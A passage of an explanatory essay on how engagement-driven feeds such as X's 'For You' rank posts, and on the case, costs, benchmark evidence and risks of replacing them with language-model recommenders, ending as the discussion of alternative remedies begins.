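# Language-model recommenders as a replacement for engagement-driven feeds: the argument and the risks to users and the open web

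## How recommendation systems allocate attention today

A recommendation system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock to show a particular person, and in what order. Such systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok. Most of them estimate how likely a person is to click on, watch, like, reply to or share each item, and put the items with the highest estimates first. These recorded actions are usually called engagement, and an engagement-driven feed orders its items mainly by predicted engagement.

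Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…*, propose a different design for the digital public sphere, in which recommenders would run on language models. These are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore read and write. Such a recommender would read the items themselves and compare them with goals that the user has put into words. The design is meant to give users more control over what they see, but it also carries risks for them and for the people whose work it would recommend. Both the benefits and the risks are hard to judge without knowing what present systems do.

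When there are more posts than a person can read, something has to allocate their attention by determining which items they see and in what order. Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day would need a little over four hours to read everything at ten seconds a post, even without any posts from strangers. A newspaper editor allocates attention when laying out the front page. Replacing a ranked feed with a strictly reverse-chronological one still allocates attention, but by a crude rule that favours people who post often and people who happened to post just before the reader opened the app. Lazar and colleagues, who criticise the present systems, concede that chronological feeds become unmanageable as a network grows, and that fresh posts crowd out slightly older ones that matter more.

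### Candidate generation, scoring, reranking

Large platforms allocate attention in stages, because a careful estimate for every item would cost too much when there are millions of them.

Candidate generation comes first and cuts millions of items to a shortlist of hundreds or thousands. It must use little computation per item. One method fetches recent posts from the accounts a person follows. Another represents the person as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as a list of the same length, *v*. These lists are called embeddings, and the system computes their dot product, *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … Training adjusts the numbers until the dot product is high for items that the person would probably engage with. Since the platform can compute the items' embeddings in advance, a request for a new feed needs only a quick search for the highest dot products. An item that misses the shortlist cannot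 appear in the feed, however well it would have scored later.

Scoring applies a more computationally intensive model to the shortlist. Lazar and colleagues describe the usual score as a weighted sum of predicted engagement, with some signals from user surveys and from classifiers that check items against the platform's policies. Reranking then reorders the shortlist to serve aims that can't be met by scoring items individually, such as variety between neighbouring items or a fair share of exposure for producers.

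Conventional recommendation systems learn from users' behaviour. They infer what an item is like largely from who engaged with it, and what a person is like by comparing their record with other people's. They can match a video to suitable viewers without any representation of what someone in the video is saying.

### The scoring formula

The core of the scoring stage fits on one line:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

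The sum includes every action the model predicts. The model learns the probabilities for each person and item from data, but people at the company choose the weights and so decide the feed's purpose.

This example uses three posts and a reader who follows all three authors. All the numbers are invented. The weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply, 2 for a repost and −200 for a report. The last column shows how the reader would rate each post if asked afterwards.

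| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Report | Score | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of a new rent law | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| Taunt aimed at people like the reader | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 1.9 |

The taunt's score is 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.01 − 200 × 0.0005 = 0.56. It ranks first in the feed, and the post she would rate highest ranks last. Nearly all of the taunt's score comes from the chance that she will reply. Lowering the reply weight from 10 to 4, with the other weights unchanged, changes the order to photo (0.27), explanation (0.22), taunt (0.20).

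Better predictions would not have helped her, because the formula counts an angry reply as a good outcome. Every probability in the table may already be exactly right.

The example also shows three meanings of "what the user wants". A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, which for this reader is taunts. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, here through her rating. A considered preference is what she would choose with good information, real options and enough self-control. It may differ from the other two, since people can misreport what they want and can also act against it. Lazar and colleagues object to current feeds largely because they track revealed preferences and neglect considered ones.

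### X's "For You" feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of a working pipeline because its engineers have published much of the code behind its algorithmic feed, "For You". They announced the first version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and followed it with larger releases in May and August.

The feed draws posts from two sources (X, 2026, README of the May release). One component, Thunder, holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning component, searches everyone else's posts with the dot-product method. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

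A second part of Phoenix scores the candidate posts. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in which each element of a sequence can draw information from other elements. X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released openly. The model uses the user's engagement history and the candidate posts to estimate how likely the user is to take each of many actions. The May README lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering over the post, as well as blocking, muting, reporting and pressing "not interested". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions.

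X then applies the formula above, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for unwelcome ones. After the system selects posts, a final round of filters removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

In May X gave the formula without the numbers. The numbers came on 13 August, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

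| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's ranking code predicts how likely a viewer is to take each action on a post, then multiplies that probability by a weight, which is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. Counts of past likes and reports don't enter the sum. Readers of the code quickly divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a correction the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight must be large to affect the score. For an ordinary post, a viewer might have a 5% chance of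 liking it and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The like term would then add 0.025 to the score, and the report term would subtract about 0.012, less than half as much.

Put X's August weights into the invented example, ignore every other term, and the order does not change: taunt 0.213, photo 0.180, explanation 0.140.

X had this problem in practice. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry. The month before, he wrote, X had given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his remarks, which included no data. The published code differs slightly from his description. As JOPR reads it, X adds 15 to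 the reply weight when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, which quadruples the weight from 5 to 20. In the example, if the reader and her holidaying friend follow each other, this smaller boost is still enough to raise the photo's score from 0.180 to 0.405 and move the taunt to second place.

Bier was responding to a study of 715 American users, whose feeds researchers recorded in September and October 2024, when an earlier ranker was in use. According to 404 Media, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but it was through replies that people engaged with content that conflicted with their stated values. The study suggests that real users resemble the reader in the example, but it was observational, so it cannot establish how much of the mismatch the ranking caused.

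### What happens after the sum

X needs a reranking stage because Phoenix's ranker scores each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is on the shortlist. X says this keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. However, it also means the ranker cannot account for repetition, such as five posts in a feed making the same joke.

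Variety has to come from adjustments made after scoring. In JOPR's account of the August code, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts to limit near-copies, and one post by a little-known author may move up to around fifteenth place. The process starts with a few thousand candidates and selects 50, of which about 35 appear on the screen.

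These rules are also choices about whose work gets seen, and X makes them by hand. X says in its May README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but this is a fair description only of the model's inputs, not of the weights or the discounts.

### What X has not published

The May release contained a miniature working model. The *Phoenix* README describes it as a frozen snapshot with four layers, although X's main README lists two. The *Phoenix* README also describes the production model as larger and says X trains it continuously on live data. Outsiders got about 537,000 sports posts to rank, all from a single six-hour window.

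X released much more in August. Antipov lists the training code, the spam and abuse scoring, and the visibility filters alongside the weights. For experiments, however, X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations. Keeping real users' engagement histories inside the company is right for privacy, but it means that nobody outside can retrain the real ranker or find out which posts it favours for which people. Outsiders can see from the formula how much a predicted reply counts, but without the trained model they can't tell whose posts will be predicted to get replies.

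The published weights also go out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the commentator Mick from early December 2026, lists the weight of a like as 0.708 and reports four changes to the weight of "not interested", which went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Reply weights have changed much more since 2023. In the code that Twitter published that year, a reply was worth 27 reposts and a like half a repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the two models predict different sets of actions.

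It is harder to tell whether X runs the same code it published on GitHub. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Small gaps in the public code already matter. Mick found new labels for posts that fish for replies, along with X's note that predicted replies do not count for posts with these labels. However, the public code lacks the final switch that would turn this rule on. Mick suspects the rule is on, but outsiders cannot check.

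### A language model's architecture without the language

X writes that the "Grok-based transformer does all the heavy lifting", which leaves open whether Grok reads and evaluates each post. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, calls Grok's role in the feed unclear.

According to the README for *Phoenix* in the May code, the ranker's inputs are identifiers for the post, the author, the part of the app and the actions the user took. The system looks up each post, author and user in a table of learned numbers. Someone who wants to try the model on a different user history edits a file of post IDs, author IDs and action codes, which contains no post text. X describes this code as representative of its internal model apart from optimisations for scale. So the engineers took only an architecture from Grok-1, one that is very good at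 finding patterns in sequences, and trained it on sequences of engagement to predict engagement.

A feed can adopt a language model's architecture and still pursue the same goal as before. The goal depends on what the model learns to predict and how those predictions are weighted, and X could have changed the network without changing either. Lazar and colleagues use "language model" broadly, for any transformer that predicts sequences of tokens, the small units into which such systems cut text or images. But their argument requires a model that can read an item and compare it with what a person says they want, which the ranker X released in May does not do.

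Other parts of X's system do analyze content. The May release includes a service named Grox, which categorizes posts and detects spam and policy violations, and the reply-bait labels that Mick describes come from a spam check that runs on Grok. A model used this way is an assistant: it labels posts, while the pipeline around it still adds up predicted engagement. An agent is a language model that controls the process. It chooses its next step, uses tools such as a search engine or a browser, examines the results and continues without a person approving each step. The published "For You" code runs its stages in a fixed order and leaves no such decisions to a model.

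## How a language-model recommender would work

A language-model recommender uses a language model to judge how well items match what the user says they want. X's ranker doesn't qualify, because it uses neither the content of posts nor users' stated wishes. A spam filter that runs on a language model doesn't qualify either, because it compares posts with the platform's rules rather than with the user's request.

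### Four designs

Researchers and companies use phrases like "LLM-based recommendation" for systems with quite different goals. Sorting them by what they optimise and who controls them gives four designs:

| Design | What it optimises | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts engagement | A weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies, viewing time and so on | The platform's engineers |
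| Assisted recommender | Whatever the surrounding pipeline adds up, which may include fit with the user's stated wishes | The platform, and the user if the platform offers a setting |
| Agent recommender | Fit with written instructions, as the model understands them | Whoever runs the agent and writes its instructions |
| Chatbot that answers | The quality of an answer, as its developer defined quality in training | The developer, and the user through the question |

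The first design needs no language at all. Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, a survey by staff of LinkedIn, Meta and Amazon among others, describe a common way to train such a ranker. One network predicts clicks, dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item) and other engagement together, and training reduces a weighted sum of its errors:

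total error = λ₁ × click error + λ₂ × dwell error + λ₃ × engagement error

Engineers set the λs before training, whereas X applies its weights later, to finished predictions.

How much an assisted recommender differs from a conventional one depends on how the pipeline uses the language model's labels, scores or reordering. For example, a platform could have a language model rate how well each post fits a user's stated interests, then give that rating a hundredth of the weight of a predicted reply. The feed would technically use a language-model recommender but behave like an engagement-driven one.

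In an agent recommender, the language model runs the process and, as Lazar and colleagues describe it, decides when to update its picture of the user. People could run such an agent for themselves, outside any platform. A company could also run one and give its own instructions priority over the user's, so the architecture alone doesn't determine who benefits.

A chatbot that answers a question gives the user a written answer instead of a list of items. This can save time, but it removes the check that comes from reading the sources oneself. In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) asked a model what Plato compares to the Form of the Good in its role of making knowledge possible. The expected answer was light, but the model answered "The Sun", even though it had retrieved passages from Wikipedia and Britannica that both mention light. A reader who saw the two passages could have caught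 the mistake.

Labels in the research literature do not reliably reflect these differences. The prompt in *AgenticRec* (2026) gives a model 20 candidate items and asks for the ten the user is most likely to buy. The model can call tools, but it is still reranking a shortlist it did not choose. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for agent recommenders, also distinguishes them from systems that merely prompt a language model for suggestions.

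### The four modules

Lazar and colleagues hold that any language-model recommender, assisted or agent, needs at least four modules.

One is a statement of the user's preferences and of relevant social values, which the user can read and correct. A policy researcher might write: "New papers on AI and jobs, and on auditing AI systems. No product announcements. Anything from my sister, Ana or Tom. At least one item a week that argues against my own views." Lazar and colleagues suggest treating some preferences as near-absolute constraints and others as much softer, and the ban on product announcements looks like the first kind. A social value such as "give people a fair picture of opposing arguments" can conflict with what a particular user wants, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

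The recommender also needs a structured record of what the user's feed has contained, including how varied its topics were and which themes recurred. Without one, it could not check whether it had already shown this week's opposing argument. Because the record covers what the system showed, it can be much less detailed than a log of everything the user did.

The system then generates a shortlist of candidates, either from a platform's own stock or by using an agent to browse the web. Here too, anything left off the shortlist is lost.

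The last module, a reasoning step, ranks the candidates using the statement and the record. Because it works in ordinary language, the user can ask why an item appeared and edit the sentence responsible. Lazar and colleagues admit that a model's written reasoning does not perfectly reflect how it reached its result. An explanation may therefore sound right but point the user to the wrong sentence.

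### One morning's digest

Lazar and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers AI papers from preprint servers (where researchers post work before peer review), institutional archives, blogs and forums, and keeps up with friends on Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon. Suppose the policy researcher asks for a digest of 15 such items every morning.

The agent first loads her statement and the record of past digests. It then fetches the night's new papers from preprint servers, new posts from blogs and forums, and her friends' posts, signing in with her accounts where a site requires it. Because other people wrote the text it fetches, the agent is open to prompt injection, in which someone plants words that the model treats as an instruction.

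The model first reads titles, abstracts and short posts in batches of a hundred and scores each item. In a second pass, it reads 20 promising papers in full alongside 60 other shortlisted items and checks the record for repetition. It then picks 15 items, writes a sentence explaining each choice, and adds the day's topics to the record.

The quantities below are invented but plausible. An English word usually takes one or two tokens.

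| Step | Items | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, title and abstract | 600 | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| Friends' posts | 400 | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Blog and forum entries | 100 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Statement and record, repeated for 11 batches | | 22,000 | |
| Second pass over the shortlist | 80 of the above | 208,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 430,000 | 20,000 |

At ten seconds an item, the researcher would need about three hours to skim the same material.

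OpenAI charges by the million tokens (Lane, 2026, *OpenAI API Pricing*). Inferse's price directory, *Models* (2026), lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At these prices, the digest costs 0.43 × $2 + 0.02 × $10 = $1.06 a day, or about $32 a month. Almost half of this pays for reading the 20 papers in full and explaining the choices.

The estimate could be much too low or much too high. It assumes that the agent goes straight to the right pages and reads them once, but real agents retry, open irrelevant pages, and resend earlier text at each step. CostPerPrompt's *Live AI API Pricing & LLM Cost Calculators* (2026) advertises its agent calculator by claiming that agents cost 10 to 30 times more than people think. This marketing claim is not a measurement, but even a tenfold increase would bring the digest to $10.60 a day. However, the same site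 describes a 50% discount for work submitted in batches, which could lower the cost of a digest prepared overnight.

An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would also be cheaper. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, puts the median price of closed models at 5.6 times that of open-weight ones. At that ratio the digest would cost 19 cents, though the cheaper model may make worse choices.

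### What falling prices have changed

The same digest would have cost $2.75 on GPT-5.6 Sol at the prices CostPerPrompt listed in early August 2026, which were $5 and $30 per million tokens. By the end of September, it would have cost over 60% less on that model's successor.

Prices in general, however, have stayed roughly flat. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. Over the month, 83% of them kept the same price, and the 252 price changes comprised 129 cuts and 123 rises. The Stochastic Parrot finds nearly flat price trends for both open and closed models released since May 2023. The main change is that the same sum now buys a better model. Someone who wants a cheaper digest does better to switch models than to wait for the current one's price to fall.

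In July 2025 Lazar and colleagues expected the cost of running language models to approach that of conventional recommenders within the life of a new platform. By late 2026 this has not happened for feeds that refresh on demand. X's pipeline starts each refresh with a few thousand candidate posts. Under the assumptions used for the digest, having GPT-6.1 Sol score 2,000 short posts against a user's statement would cost about 58 cents per refresh, while scoring only the final 50 would cost under two cents. This difference explains much of the appeal of assisted recommenders, in which a cheaper system selects a small set of posts and the language model scores only those.

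Speed is another reason for this approach, because all stages of a live recommender have to finish within tens of milliseconds, according to *How Can Recommender Systems Benefit from Large Language Models* (2023). That survey recommends computing the model's outputs in advance and storing them, or using language models where people tolerate a wait, as in conversation. Storage works well for facts about an item, such as its topic or tone, which a system can work out once for everybody. It works less well for the match between an item and one person's statement, which changes with every reader and every edit. A system that prepares a digest overnight has time to compute these matches.

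### Finding candidates without one central index

The digest began with sources the researcher already knew. To find others, an agent has to search, and it is most efficient for one organisation to index everything. That would recreate the concentration of power Lazar and colleagues want to escape. They reply that small local models could draw up a rough shortlist for stronger models to refine. They add that even if a single shared index were necessary, the organisation running it would not need to take on platforms' other functions.

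Zhong and colleagues tested how well an agent searches without a central index. They took 18.4 million documents from 100 large websites and gave each site its own search index. In one arrangement, a model chose which sites to query and a search tool fetched the documents. In another, each site also had its own agent, and the user's agent had to negotiate with the site agents. For comparison, the same models could search a single index of all the documents. The table gives the share of 354 web searches in which the right document appeared among the first five results.

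| Model | One central index | Separate sites, search tool | Separate sites, own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.8% | 60.2% | 58.5% |

The weakest model's score drops sharply when the index is split up, while the strongest model's drops by four or five points. On 53 factual questions, Gemini-3-Flash did better without the central index, answering 36 correctly compared with 32 with it, though a difference of four questions is weak evidence. All of these models are old by December 2026 standards, so the remaining gap has probably shrunk further.

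The models also failed for different reasons. In 65% of the cases where the small model Qwen3-14B missed a document, it had never contacted the site that held it. For Gemini-3-Flash, that share was 31%. In the rest of its misses, Gemini-3-Flash had reached a site that held the document, and the researchers attributed the failure to the site's own agent. A capable agent recommender would therefore depend on the quality of search at thousands of websites it does not control.

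A larger obstacle is that this test had only 100 sites, few enough for descriptions of them all to fit in the model's instructions. The open web has far too many for that, so the agent would need a directory. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes one in which each site publishes a short file at a standard address, stating what kinds of content it has and on what terms. Search engines for agents would index these files instead of the full pages. This index would be much lighter than Google's, so more organisations could afford to maintain one. However, agents would still depend on an index, and on websites to describe themselves honestly.

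Recommendation went far worse than search in the same benchmark. The task was to suggest the page a person would visit next, given their browsing history. The best combination of model and method placed the right page in the top five in 4 of 281 cases. Central indexing hardly helped, with at most 3 cases. So the difficulty lies in guessing what someone wants from their browsing history, whoever owns the index.

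He, Liu and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty on a larger scale in *ORBIT*. They collected browsing sessions from consenting Americans and replaced each page with a similar public one to protect privacy. A recommender then had to pick the next page out of 87 million. In their own method, a language model read the titles of the pages visited so far and wrote a search query. With DeepSeek-V3, this method placed the right page in the first ten results in 13 of 1,024 sessions. HLLM, a recommender built on a language model and trained on Amazon book reviews, did so in 9. The right page was in the first hundred results in 38 sessions with DeepSeek-V3 and 18 with HLLM.

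These numbers are tiny, but picking ten pages at random would succeed about once in nine million tries. The comparison also somewhat favors the query writers, because HLLM was trained on books, not web pages.

One session shows how the guessing goes wrong. The user had looked at pages about the *Predator* films and later about the game series *The Last of Us*. GPT-4o wrote a query about *Predator*, while GPT-4.1 wrote one about two characters in *The Last of Us 2* and found the page.

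Search engines add to the difficulty because they are designed for a different kind of question. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *WebRec*, point out that searching the web for "What will the user buy next?" returns little of use, and that relevant remarks in the results are buried in forum chatter and advertising. Their system has the model draft a recommendation, then builds the search query from words in the draft that carry a lot of meaning but that the model was unsure about.

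Part of this problem goes away when users write down what they want. Someone who asks for new papers on auditing AI systems has already written most of a search query, and in search the split index only slightly reduced a good model's performance. It is harder to serve users who want to be surprised or can't say what they want.

### Accuracy against conventional recommenders

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, ran 17 language models and a range of conventional systems on five datasets covering fashion, news, video, books and music. Each system saw what a user had chosen before and had to predict whether they would click on a further item. The measure, AUC, is roughly the chance that a system scores an item the user chose above one they did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the five datasets:

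| System | AUC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without training on the task | 0.523 | not given |
| GLM-4 (9 billion parameters), without training on the task | 0.623 | 9.69 s |
| Best conventional system using item identifiers only | 0.683 | 0.69 ms |
| Best conventional system given a language model's numerical summaries of items | 0.717 | 1.32 ms |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters), trained on the task | 0.758 | 7.68 s |

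Without additional training, the language models did worse than systems that knew only who had chosen each item. After training on about 100,000 examples per dataset, the larger language models did better than those systems. The best one beat the best conventional system by just under six per cent but took about 5,800 times as long. These times are for a single ordinary processor, and the specialised chips that companies use would reduce the difference in speed but not eliminate it.

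This pattern is awkward for the proposal by Lazar and colleagues, because the winning models learned from the kind of behavioural data their design is meant to avoid. The untrained models are closer to the proposal, but they had to infer preferences from a list of past choices instead of reading a written statement. They were also weak models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its score is little guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform. A study by Ramos and colleagues, which Lazar and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It found that recommenders using written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns tastes from many people's ratings.

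*Augment or Not* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) separates recommenders that rely on a language model alone from those that add other techniques. It tested how well each system predicted a customer's next item, using Amazon purchase data from 2023. For musical instruments, SASRec, a conventional system published in 2018, put the right item in its top ten 3.8% of the time. Four of the five systems that relied on a language model alone scored between 2.1% and 2.6%, and the fifth reached 4.2%. The best augmented system reached 5.2%. That system turns each item's description into a short code and then learns which codes tend to follow one another, so it uses language to describe the items but still predicts mostly from purchase records.

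*Can LLMs Recommend as well as Modern RecSys* (Vasile, Bompaire and colleagues, 2025) is much more negative. It concludes that language models without special training trail modern systems by 15% to 60% in ranking accuracy. The researchers work for Criteo, an advertising company whose business depends on recommenders trained on behaviour. The results in their table are more mixed than that range suggests, from 67% worse to 8.5% better, and the models in it include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

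They also say that language models do worst where the data record behaviour such as clicks, and best where people have judged relevance explicitly. One study in their table shows the opposite pattern, with GPT-4 falling 3% behind on clicks on songs and 15% behind on human judgements of search results. The review leaves out language models trained for the task, the group that did best in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It is fair evidence only that older models made poor shopping recommenders without training for the task.

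### Memorised test data

Many of these results may still overstate how well language models recommend, because the models were trained on much of the public internet, including popular test sets. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama-3.1 405B on MovieLens-1M, a collection of a million film ratings that recommender researchers have used for two decades. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that models that have memorised more of MovieLens-1M also recommend better on it. Model size could also explain this correlation, since larger models both memorise more and reason better.

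Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, separated memorization from skill by deliberately leaking test data. They trained one copy of a language model on a tenth of a dataset, including some of the test data, and left another copy clean. Then they built the same recommender on each. On MovieLens-1M, the leak raised AUC by 29.3% for user-film pairs in the leaked data and by 2.6% for other pairs. For Amazon books the figures were 11.1% and 1.0%, so nearly all of the improvement was recall. Leaking unrelated datasets made the recommenders worse, by 12% to 26% on MovieLens-1M.

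It is less clear how much this happens by accident. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a stricter check, which gives a model all but the last item in a user's record and counts how often the model names the missing one. Three open models did so in 0.03% to 0.22% of cases on MovieLens-1M, and at no measurable rate for books or beauty products. None of these models was GPT-4, and naming one person's last film is harder than reproducing parts of the dataset. Together, the studies give reason to distrust any MovieLens score from a large closed model, but to worry much less about results on obscure data. By keeping their test sessions hidden, He and colleagues avoid most of the problem.

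Some memorization is legitimate, because a recommender is supposed to learn that buyers of one item often go on to buy another. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) examines this memorization using Amazon data for sports goods, toys and beauty products. According to the summary in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026), much of the language models' advantage came from cases where the right item had directly followed one of the user's earlier items in the training data. The models did better by remembering sequences of purchases, as conventional recommenders also do, and much less by understanding what the products are.

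*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) raises an objection that applies to every accuracy figure above. Such tests reward a system for finding what people chose under an earlier recommender, and give no credit for a better item they never saw. The reader in the earlier example replies to taunts but rates them 1.9 out of 5. A test built from her replies would count the taunt as the right answer and mark down a recommender that followed her stated wishes by leaving it out. To find out whether language models serve stated or considered preferences better, researchers would have to show people both feeds and ask them.

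## The argument for replacing engagement-driven feeds

Lazar and colleagues do not rest their case on accuracy. They argue that a language-model recommender could be about as useful as an engagement-driven feed while avoiding four faults that such feeds have. They circulated a first version in 2024 and revised it in July 2025. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Current recommenders depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, read people's wishes off their behaviour, and weaken attentional agency, which is a person's ability to direct their own attention deliberately and for reasons.
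2. These are faults even if feeds do not cause polarisation or the other social ills that critics blame on them.
3. Language models can judge what an item contains, and whether it fits what a user wants, without behavioural data from millions of people.
4. Recommenders built on such models can run outside the platforms and without the platforms' cooperation.
5. Researchers can overcome the obstacles that remain.

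The conclusion is that language-model recommenders can displace the present systems, and that people who want a better digital public sphere should use them.

### Can, should and will

The claims that language-model recommenders can, should and will replace engagement-driven feeds each need different support. Whether they can depends on what the models can do, what they can access and what they cost, which premises 3 to 5 cover. Whether they should depends on the faults described in premises 1 and 2, whether a cheaper remedy exists, and what new harms the replacement would bring. Lazar and colleagues direct their recommendation mainly at technical researchers, whom they urge to work on the approach. This is a modest demand, because building and testing a system takes much less evidence to justify than moving a billion people onto it.

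Whether the replacement happens depends on who would profit from it, not on the five premises. Lazar and colleagues suggest that the rise of language-model recommenders may be a foregone conclusion because so many companies want agents to become the general interface to computers. But an agent run by Meta for Meta's benefit would fulfil that forecast without fixing any of the four faults. They acknowledge this and expect recommenders developed only inside the dominant firms to inherit those firms' incentives.

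### A precursor from 2019

The idea predates ChatGPT. In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that would let people describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and would then shift its suggestions slightly toward those goals. They also proposed a monthly summary of how a person had divided their time between, say, politics and sport, with a way to set a preferred division.

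They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on the big recommender-driven services, or 100 million years every year. They supposed that better recommendations would improve that time by 1%, which puts the annual loss from not having them at a million years of healthy life. That figure depends on the 1%, which is a guess.

Vendrov and Nixon also asked why nobody had already built such systems if they would be so valuable. They thought the research was too hard and risky for a single company to fund, and its benefits too easy for rivals to copy. They expected heavy investment once somebody showed that the approach was practical and profitable. They estimated a roughly 30% chance that this picture was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine their analysis. They also warned that the technique would work equally well for other purposes, such as increasing anger instead of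 reducing it.

In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak, but said their main argument did not strongly depend on it. Lazar and colleagues do the same in premise 2.

### The four faults

Lazar and colleagues hold that current systems depend on surveillance and would degrade sharply without continuous records of what people saw, clicked and lingered on. Meta's own *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how a person has engaged with similar content among the signals the system uses. Some techniques protect individual records, such as federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that the raw data stay there. Lazar and colleagues argue that these techniques leave the collective harms in place, because a company still learns how whole populations behave and people who know that everything is monitored may still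 hold back.

Relying on behavioural data also favours large companies. More users produce more records, which improve the recommendations, which attract more users. To collect the records, a company has to be the intermediary in most of what its users do online. A few firms therefore end up steering the attention of billions, and the owner of one of them can change what all those people see.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour confuses revealed preferences with considered ones. A reader who replies to taunts, for example, may not want to see more of them. It also misses what people want only collectively. Someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but they can't convey this to a ranking system by clicking on any post.

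Engagement-driven feeds limit users' attentional agency because they learn from quick, automatic reactions and give users few ways to correct what they have learned. Where controls exist, only a small minority of users use them. Lazar and colleagues add that merely believing in algorithmic control does damage, because people who think a feed steers their opponents' attention may blame disagreement on manipulation and trust those opponents less.

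An essay from June 2026 largely agrees with this last criticism. Civic Tech Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces the essay and links it to the Threads account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to the essay, the system learns from what people tap, watch and share, but they can't really tell it what they want. Choosing whom to follow used to give them some control, but that tool "quietly stopped working" as recommended posts filled the main feeds. The essay makes no concessions about surveillance or power, and it defends recommendations as the reason an unknown creator can find an audience overnight.

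### Faults without polarisation

Premise 2 lets the argument withstand much of the evidence that could count against it. Lazar and colleagues call the research on whether recommenders cause social harm mixed, and they warn against assuming that technology alone determines what happens to a society. If people are hostile to each other for other reasons, a better recommender may do little to reduce that hostility, but engagement-driven feeds would still have the four faults.

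But the premise also narrows the argument. If feeds do little damage to politics or well-being, the remaining objection is to how they work, and a user who doesn't mind the logging would have little reason to pay for an alternative or to write out what they want. Lazar and colleagues say little about why mass tracking is wrong apart from its effects. They cite a large literature that treats it as presumptively objectionable and infer that, if current recommenders need it, researchers should explore designs that don't. Without evidence of harm, the premise supports little more than that exploration.

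### Repairing the feeds instead

Lazar and colleagues consider other remedies and find each of them insufficient.

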